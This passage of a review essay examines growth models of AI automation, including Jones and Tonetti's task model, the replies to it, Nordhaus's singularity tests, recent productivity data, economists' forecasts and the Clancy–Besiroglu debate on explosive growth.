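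This steady growth depends on the assumed pace of automation, however. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 2%, the same formula would give growth of 20%. Weak links limit the gain from each round of automation, but growth also depends on how quickly the rounds follow one another.

Spending shifts between tasks at the same time. In the two-task example with σ at 0.5, each task starts with half of all spending. If the first becomes 100 times more plentiful, its share falls to about 1%, and growth in total output then comes almost entirely from growth in the second. This is the Baumol effect that Benjamin Jones described for corn. The same effect keeps the owners of machines from receiving all income. Automation raises capital's share of income because machines do more tasks, while better machines lower it because each automated task gets cheaper. Benjamin Jones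 and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that these two forces can balance well before automation is complete.

Growth in this framework generally explodes only if machines take over the last human task at a finite date. The economy then behaves like Davidson's example of robots that can do any job, and output becomes infinite at a finite date if machines also do all the research. As in his models, automating research alone causes an explosion only if φ is above 0.

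Automating 99% of tasks in a decade would still cause an enormous boom, but growth would then fall back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 1%.

### What automation has contributed so far

Jones and Tonetti set out to measure the pace of automation in the American economy since 1950, which Aghion and colleagues had assumed. They let machines and workers improve at different speeds at each task, and assume that a firm automates a task as soon as machines become cheaper than workers.

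One consequence is that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. At the moment a firm replaces a worker, the two cost the same. The gain comes in later years, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker would hardly have improved. In their accounting,

TFP growth = growth common to all tasks + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than workers)

The first term covers workers' own improvement and sources such as better organisation. To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistics record. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. They call this their "heroic measurement". By these estimates, machines did a third of tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975,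 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so the human share shrank by about 1.7% a year.

They also assume that the tasks firms automate next take at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that work people find hard, such as chess, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

The main result follows in three steps:

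- After adjusting for labour's share of income, output per unit of labour grew by 2.3% a year.
- With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 points, which leaves roughly −0.1% for the growth common to all tasks.
- TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than workers.

Workers' slow improvement is less surprising than it sounds, because the official figures already exclude the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today is at writing an essay without a computer than a graduate was in 1950.

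They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the old ones. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, because the tasks still done by people, the weak links, would have limited output. Capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% to almost nothing.

These results are fragile. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum lead of machines over workers falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the estimate for software turns negative. The loss from freezing automation is 57% with σ at 0.1 and 134% with σ at 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. The estimates have also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti put the lead at no less than 5 points in January 2026 and no less than 3 points across all industries in March. In a February seminar they attributed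 around half of past growth to automation, according to Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The general finding that most gains came from extending machines to new tasks is plausible, and much more reliable than any of the percentages.

### Two simulations of the future

In the second half of Jones and Tonetti's paper, automation results from research. People spend a fixed share of output on research, ideas improve machines much more than they improve workers, and machines take over tasks once they become cheaper than people. More automation raises output, which pays for more research, and that leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured.

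They run the model twice, once with AI continuing the historical pattern of American business and once with machines throughout the economy improving as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table uses the draft of 29 March 2026, which is marked "Preliminary — the numbers may change".

| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
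| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| What eventually happens | growth rises very slowly towards 19% | income becomes infinite around 2060 |

Under past patterns, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In slightly newer simulations that Jones showed to Stanford alumni on 1 May 2026, the gain was 15%, and the computer-like economy sped up more than in the earlier ones, with growth reaching 13% in 2040. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued Jones and Tonetti's paper as a working paper that November.

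Both runs assume that some human tasks always remain but that their share shrinks towards zero. Jones and Tonetti also found that if people must do 3% of tasks for ever, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes even with past patterns, although only after about two centuries in the February version. If past patterns continue, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so growth figures from the coming decades would not show whether people will always be needed for some tasks.

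A single number explains why the two runs differ so much. Suppose output rises by 1%. Research spending rises with it, ideas follow, and the new ideas raise output per person again, by Φ per cent. If Φ is below 1, the feedback weakens and growth settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 for the run with past patterns and 2.06 for the computer-like economy. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives the 19% in the table.

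The size of Φ matters far more here than whether it is above or below 1. That 19% is not a serious forecast, since a Φ of 0.90 would give 9%. Raising φ from −2 to −1.8 would push Φ just above 1 and turn the slow approach into an explosion, but it would make almost no difference over a century. An economy growing at 2% with a Φ of 1.02 would take more than 2,000 years to reach infinity, by the earlier formula for hyperbolic growth with Φ − 1 in place of B.

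For the computer-like economy, the same formula gives 23 years from the start, while the full simulation, which begins in 2020, takes nearly 40. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links. Growth would pass 30% only about three years before the end, so even their fastest run leaves little room for explosive growth before the 2050s. Even on its own assumptions, the run's dates are too early, because it starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the American average, and the economy has not grown at that pace since. If other machines start improving like computers only in 2030, the explosion moves to around 2070.

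### Replies from people who expect faster growth

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) is the most detailed reply that engages with the equations. Coey accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but thinks its building blocks would have been familiar to any growth economist ten years ago.

He first objects that, in the model, a single stock of ideas raises the productivity of machines by the same proportion in every task, so inventors never concentrate on whatever is holding output back. In practice they would have a strong incentive to do so. In the two-task example, the remaining task ends up with 99% of spending, so whoever automated it would earn a fortune. But inventors had the same incentive in the past, and the measured pace of 1.7% a year already includes its effects. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes it easier to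 solve the bottleneck problems that inventors were already trying to solve.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a third input, alongside people and machines, with a stock that grows through its own investment. This would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. Mathematically, though, a digital worker that can do a task is very close to a machine that can do it, and the model already lets machines multiply through investment. The new input would instead change which tasks something other than a person can do, and how fast that list grows. The case for it is strong for office work but weaker for tasks that need hands, which digital workers cannot do without robots.

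Coey's objection to the idea production function has a larger effect on the numbers. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ. If φ rose from −2 to −1 in the run with past patterns, Φ would be about 1.4, and the formula would put the infinite date a little over a century away. Coey also notes that the model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself, the loop that most interests AI researchers. He does not estimate these changes, and he concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

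In July 2026 the blogger Bayesian Investor criticised the paper after hearing Charles Jones speak at the forecasting conference Manifest. The blogger accepts most of the model but disputes its inputs. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, which is too early to show the effect of recent AI. The blogger expects robots that do general work as well as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest run.

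The paper lists tasks that people seem likely to do for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. Some weak links, such as energy, would remain, but σ would no longer tie growth to human labour.

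If σ is 0.3 and machines accumulate as fast as output, ten years of growth at 30% a year would require the share of tasks that people do to fall from 19% to about 3%. That is about a sixfold drop, and the hardest tasks would come last. From 1950 to 2023, the share fell from 67% to 19%, a drop of about three and a half times over 73 years.

As evidence that this is possible, Bayesian Investor cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly. Those tasks are mostly software and other computer work. The post asserts that the trend extends to physical work, citing some results on robot dexterity. The point about the data is fair, because figures that end by 2023 cannot show whether automation has sped up since then. Jones and Tonetti allow for that possibility with their computer-like run, but there is no evidence yet on how likely it is.

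Moll and Imas (2026) start from a similar point in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* but reach a more sceptical conclusion. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively and note that a textbook model can turn this into explosive economic growth. But the result requires automation across the whole economy, soon, and continued high spending on whatever gets automated. It fails if people spend instead on goods they want other people to provide, on jobs too messy to automate or on scarce materials. Firms must also invest enough to produce the extra output and find buyers for it, AI must speed up research, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. Because all these conditions have to hold together, Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

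Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, expect good enough AI to overcome such obstacles together. That seems right for messy jobs and research, but less convincing for scarce land and people's preference for human company, because better AI does not remove either.

### Jones in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*

Charles Jones (2026) starts from the view that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026, he sets out two scenarios for the next 25 to 30 years. In one, AI automates software, then most cognitive work, then research and physical work, and growth accelerates sharply. In the other, AI is the latest in a line of inventions that have each helped keep American growth at 2%. He thinks both are possible and expects something in between.

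He doubts a quick acceleration because the long-run growth rate has not changed since 1870, even though electric light, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet transformed life and made research more productive. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

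He illustrates the limit with a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. Output rises by 19%, according to Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of the journal's managing editor. That matches the formula above if σ is 0.2 and no displaced workers or equipment move to other work. If they did move, and were equally productive elsewhere, the gain would be about 138%. Treating 19% as the most that cognitive AI could add therefore means assuming both that σ is 0.2 and that nothing moves.

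Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He writes that American growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He finds self-driving cars a useful guide to the timing, because the American defence research agency DARPA held its robot-car race more than 20 years ago, in 2005. Anthropic approached him about a job after he had finished the article, and on 30 June 2026 he went on leave from Stanford to work there.

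He also draws a conclusion about risk that most of the growth literature leaves out. An economy becomes much richer only when nearly every link improves, but an attacker needs to break only one. Someone could use AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI can do the rest of the economy's work. On this reasoning, bottlenecks delay explosive growth more than they delay the dangers.

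## What do growth data and economists' forecasts now show?

An economy heading for explosive growth should show signs of it well before growth reaches 30% a year. The economist William Nordhaus identified six such signs and looked for them in American statistics. Nordhaus (2017), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found two of them, both weak, and concluded that a singularity was not near. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*.

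### Six signs of a singularity

Nordhaus's main model has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The other is labour, which stands in for everything else. As in Davidson's models, the outcome depends on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is above 1. If it is, information capital earns a growing share of income until output is nearly proportional to it. The economy then approaches the Y = A × K case described earlier, and

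growth rate of output = h + s × Y ÷ K

Here h is the yearly improvement in information capital and s is the share of output that people invest. Y ÷ K rises at the rate h, so growth speeds up without limit.

Nordhaus simulated this with a constant workforce, a σ of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. By year 80, wages were tripling every year, although nearly all income went to the owners of capital. He defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year, which the simulated economy reached when capital's share of income passed 80%.

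The table sets his results beside newer figures.

| Sign | Nordhaus's result | Newer American figures |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Still disputed; Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 |
| Accelerating productivity | Negative | TFP grew 1.0% a year in 2019–25 and 1.3% in 2000–07 |
| Rising capital share of income | Weakly positive, about 100 years away | 47% in business outside farming, a record |
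| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative | In 2025 capital input grew 2.7% and output 2.6% |
| Rising share of information capital | Weakly positive, over 100 years away | Software and research growing in weight, equipment not |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology, which would reveal unmeasured progress | Negative | Total TFP grew only 0.8% in 2025 |

The clearest change is in capital's share. Workers in American business received 53.0% of its output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). By Nordhaus's method, the remaining 47% is capital's share. If it keeps rising at the rate he measured after 2000, 0.47 percentage points a year, it will reach 80% in about 2097. He projected 2100, give or take 20 years, so a decade of new data has hardly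 changed the date. He also warned that economists did not understand why the share was rising, and a singularity is only one possible reason.

TFP growth has recovered from a low point but has not passed earlier rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) gives 0.6% a year for 2007–19 and 1.0% for 2019–25, though growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. In the Bureau's *Productivity, output, and inputs*, capital grew 0.7 points a year faster than output between 1990 and 2007, but only 0.1 points faster between 2019 and 2024. Nordhaus used a different measure of capital, which had been falling slowly relative to output since 1960. Neither measure shows the accelerating rise his model requires.

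The evidence from information capital is mixed, as it was for Nordhaus. Research, software and other intellectual property accounted for 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in capital in 2024, up from 1.4 points of 3.0% in 2019. Computers and other information equipment contributed only 0.3 points, the second annual fall in a row. The detailed figures end in 2024, so they miss the latest part of the boom in data centres.

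Nordhaus also asked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that technology makes cheaper, which would speed up growth. Across 89 categories of American spending between 1929 and 2012, the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. He estimated that such shifts lowered annual growth by about 0.1 percentage points. Even a strong shift towards goods that are getting cheaper would raise total growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving sector.

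His tests are good evidence that the American economy was not already on an explosive path. They are much weaker evidence about what happens if AI becomes able to do most work, because they measure how well past machines replaced labour. Nordhaus made a similar distinction, noting that output per pilot doubles when an aeroplane needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. In his simulation σ never changes, so the warning signs build up over decades. If σ jumped when AI crossed some threshold, the signs would appear late. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we approaching the singularity* accepted the tests as evidence against a singularity soon, but still saw a meaningful chance of an early one. The commenter would put the chance by 2100 below 50% on such economic arguments alone.

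### Productivity since 2023

American businesses have become more productive since generative AI spread, but not by an unusual amount. The figures below cover businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of American output.

| Period | Output per hour | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
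| Year to third quarter of 2026 (preliminary) | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year of 2007–19 but the same as the average since 1947. Output growth has slowed since 2024.

The timing suggests that AI is not the main cause of the recovery. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff of the Federal Reserve Board, judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity growth is small so far and that the pickup mostly predates generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. But Carollo and colleagues also think large and lasting effects are likely, because AI is spreading widely, improving steadily and leading to other inventions. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors,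 although its effect is not clear in aggregate data.

The Vietnamese news site CafeF (2026) reports in *Ngân hàng Trung ương Anh dội "gáo nước lạnh" vào cơn sốt* that British firms in a Bank of England survey credit AI with raising their productivity by about 0.5% over three years, or 0.1–0.2 points a year. They expect about 0.9 points a year over the next three. Both figures are managers' estimates rather than measured productivity. The Bank also estimates that AI-related activity may account for nearly a fifth of British growth since the start of 2026, mostly from developing and installing AI. This spending adds to output even if the firms that use AI become no more productive, so a rise in output during an investment boom is weak evidence of whether AI is replacing labour.

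### Estimates for the next ten years

The best-known low estimate is the economist Daron Acemoglu's, from 2024, that AI will add about 0.07 points a year to American TFP growth over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI is likely to affect by the average cost saving on them. For example, a 15% saving on tasks worth 5% of output raises TFP by 0.75% over the decade, or about 0.075 points a year. His estimate is low because he thinks most of the tasks within AI's reach are low in value, too hard to automate reliably, or both.

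Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year with a central estimate of about 0.7 points, ten times as high. The same arithmetic gives their figure if AI saves 30% on a quarter of output. They disagree with Acemoglu mainly about how many tasks firms can profitably hand to AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews these estimates along with later ones from economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American forecasting group.

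| Estimate | What it covers | Points added to growth each year | Total gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Output and productivity by 2035 | about 0.15 | 1.5% |
| OECD economists, 2024 | TFP | 0.25–0.6 | 2.5–6% |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | TFP | 0.5–1.3 | 5–14% |
| OECD, 2025 | Output per hour, countries most exposed to AI | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14% |

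Even the highest of these figures is far below the fourteenfold rise that ten years of explosive growth would bring. We cannot yet tell from recent statistics which figure is closest to the truth. Growth in output per hour changed by about a percentage point from one year to the next, and the latest revision raised the growth rates for 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points each, almost three times the annual effect that Acemoglu estimates for AI.

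These estimates don't directly test Davidson's argument, because none assumes that AI can do nearly all human work. Aghion and Bunel started from a study of which tasks GPT-4, a model from 2023, could help with. They also expected the gains to fade unless AI automated the production of ideas, the step Davidson's case depends on. The low estimates are a reasonable guide to a decade in which AI remains a tool for some office tasks, but they become less relevant the more tasks AI can do.

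### Asking economists about advanced AI

The survey that Davidson called the most compelling evidence for slow growth had an average forecast of 2.1% annual growth in output per person, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If growth were 30% for ten of the next 80 years and 2.1% for the other 70, the average would be about 5.2%, almost three standard deviations above the forecast. On a bell curve, the probability of an average at least that high is about 0.2%, compared with Davidson's 10% or more. But this survey also had no question about AI, so it could not show whether the economists had rejected the argument or never thought about it.

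Karger and colleagues, with funding from Open Philanthropy, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 (summarised in Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The median respondent in each group expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above the 1.7–2.0% typical of official and private projections.

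The respondents then made the same forecasts under three assumptions about what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it does almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, though people might still be slow to adopt it. On average, the economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%.

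Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected output to grow by only 3.5% a year by 2050. At that rate the economy doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. The models in Davidson's report and in GATE give growth several times higher for AI of roughly this ability.

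Slow adoption alone can hardly explain the gap, because firms have twenty years to adjust in the scenario, from 2030 to 2050. The economists must also expect lasting limits, such as essential human tasks, scarce inputs, regulation or a preference for human services. For their main forecasts, they cited adoption, past growth rates, ageing, infrastructure and the record of earlier technologies. Some may have started from 2% and adjusted upwards. Their answers varied much more in the rapid scenario than in the main forecast, so the median does not reflect how much doubt there is.

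Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from different views of how soon it would arrive. By contrast, the gap between Davidson's view and Erdil and Besiroglu's came mostly from the arrival date.

### Where two informed people disagree

The economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch debated the economic part of this argument in *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. They assumed AI that can do most or all human tasks, and called growth explosive if it reached at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10–20%, with most of that on growth near the low end of the explosive range. By the end, Besiroglu considered anything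 from 25% to 75% reasonable.

Clancy and Besiroglu agreed on more than one would expect from these numbers. Clancy accepted that growth has accelerated before, that AI could restore the feedback between output and ideas, and that growth would probably rise. Besiroglu accepted that explosive growth most likely requires automation that is complete or much faster than in the past.

They disagreed mainly about how fast automation would proceed. Clancy relied on Aghion and colleagues' point that growth had stayed at 2% through a century of automation. Besiroglu replied that past machines each took over a small part of production and needed costly changes around them, whereas one AI system might take over many tasks at once. Computing power can also grow quickly with investment. He expected the world's computing power to grow from enough to automate 20% of tasks to enough to automate 90% within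 a few decades. Clancy answered that the enormous growth in AI computing over the previous decade had not yet sped up the economy.

Besiroglu also argued that output could rise 10- to 100-fold even if people still had to do a quarter of tasks. The formula for freed workers in the previous section gives a 16-fold rise if σ is 0.5 and about a 7-fold rise if σ is 0.3. Even a 7-fold rise over ten years means growth of about 22% a year, enough to meet their definition of explosive growth. Over thirty years, it means about 7% a year. On these figures, the speed of automation matters more than the exact value of σ, provided displaced workers can do the remaining jobs.

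Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to reduce the speed. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. A robot may have to learn a trade as slowly as an apprentice, because the data do not exist until someone does the work. Many professions require a licence, audiences want human performers, and rival advertisers or political parties might use AI only to cancel out each other's efforts. Besiroglu thought effort would overcome much of this. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, simulations could replace some experiments, and the gains from automation would create pressure to change restrictive laws. Clancy found these replies speculative.

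Clancy claimed that the obstacles together would probably be enough to prevent explosive growth, not that any one of them would be. His conclusion depends on how independent the obstacles are. With ten obstacles, each with an 80% chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all ten is about 11% if they are independent, which is within Clancy's range. If the obstacles are either all overcome or all remain, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue in their review, the chance is 80%. Better AI might well shorten both experiments and training, but it is less clear why it would also change licensing laws or make audiences prefer machines.

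Besiroglu and Clancy also differed over how much to trust the models. Besiroglu counted the agreement of several growth models with the long historical record as evidence. Clancy thought models built to explain 2% growth could indicate that growth would rise, but not by how much, since simplifications that are harmless at 2% may matter a great deal at 20%. He connected this to his doubts about AI, arguing that if careful reasoning cannot predict an economy so far outside experience, a machine that reasons much better than people may also change the world less than its builders expect.
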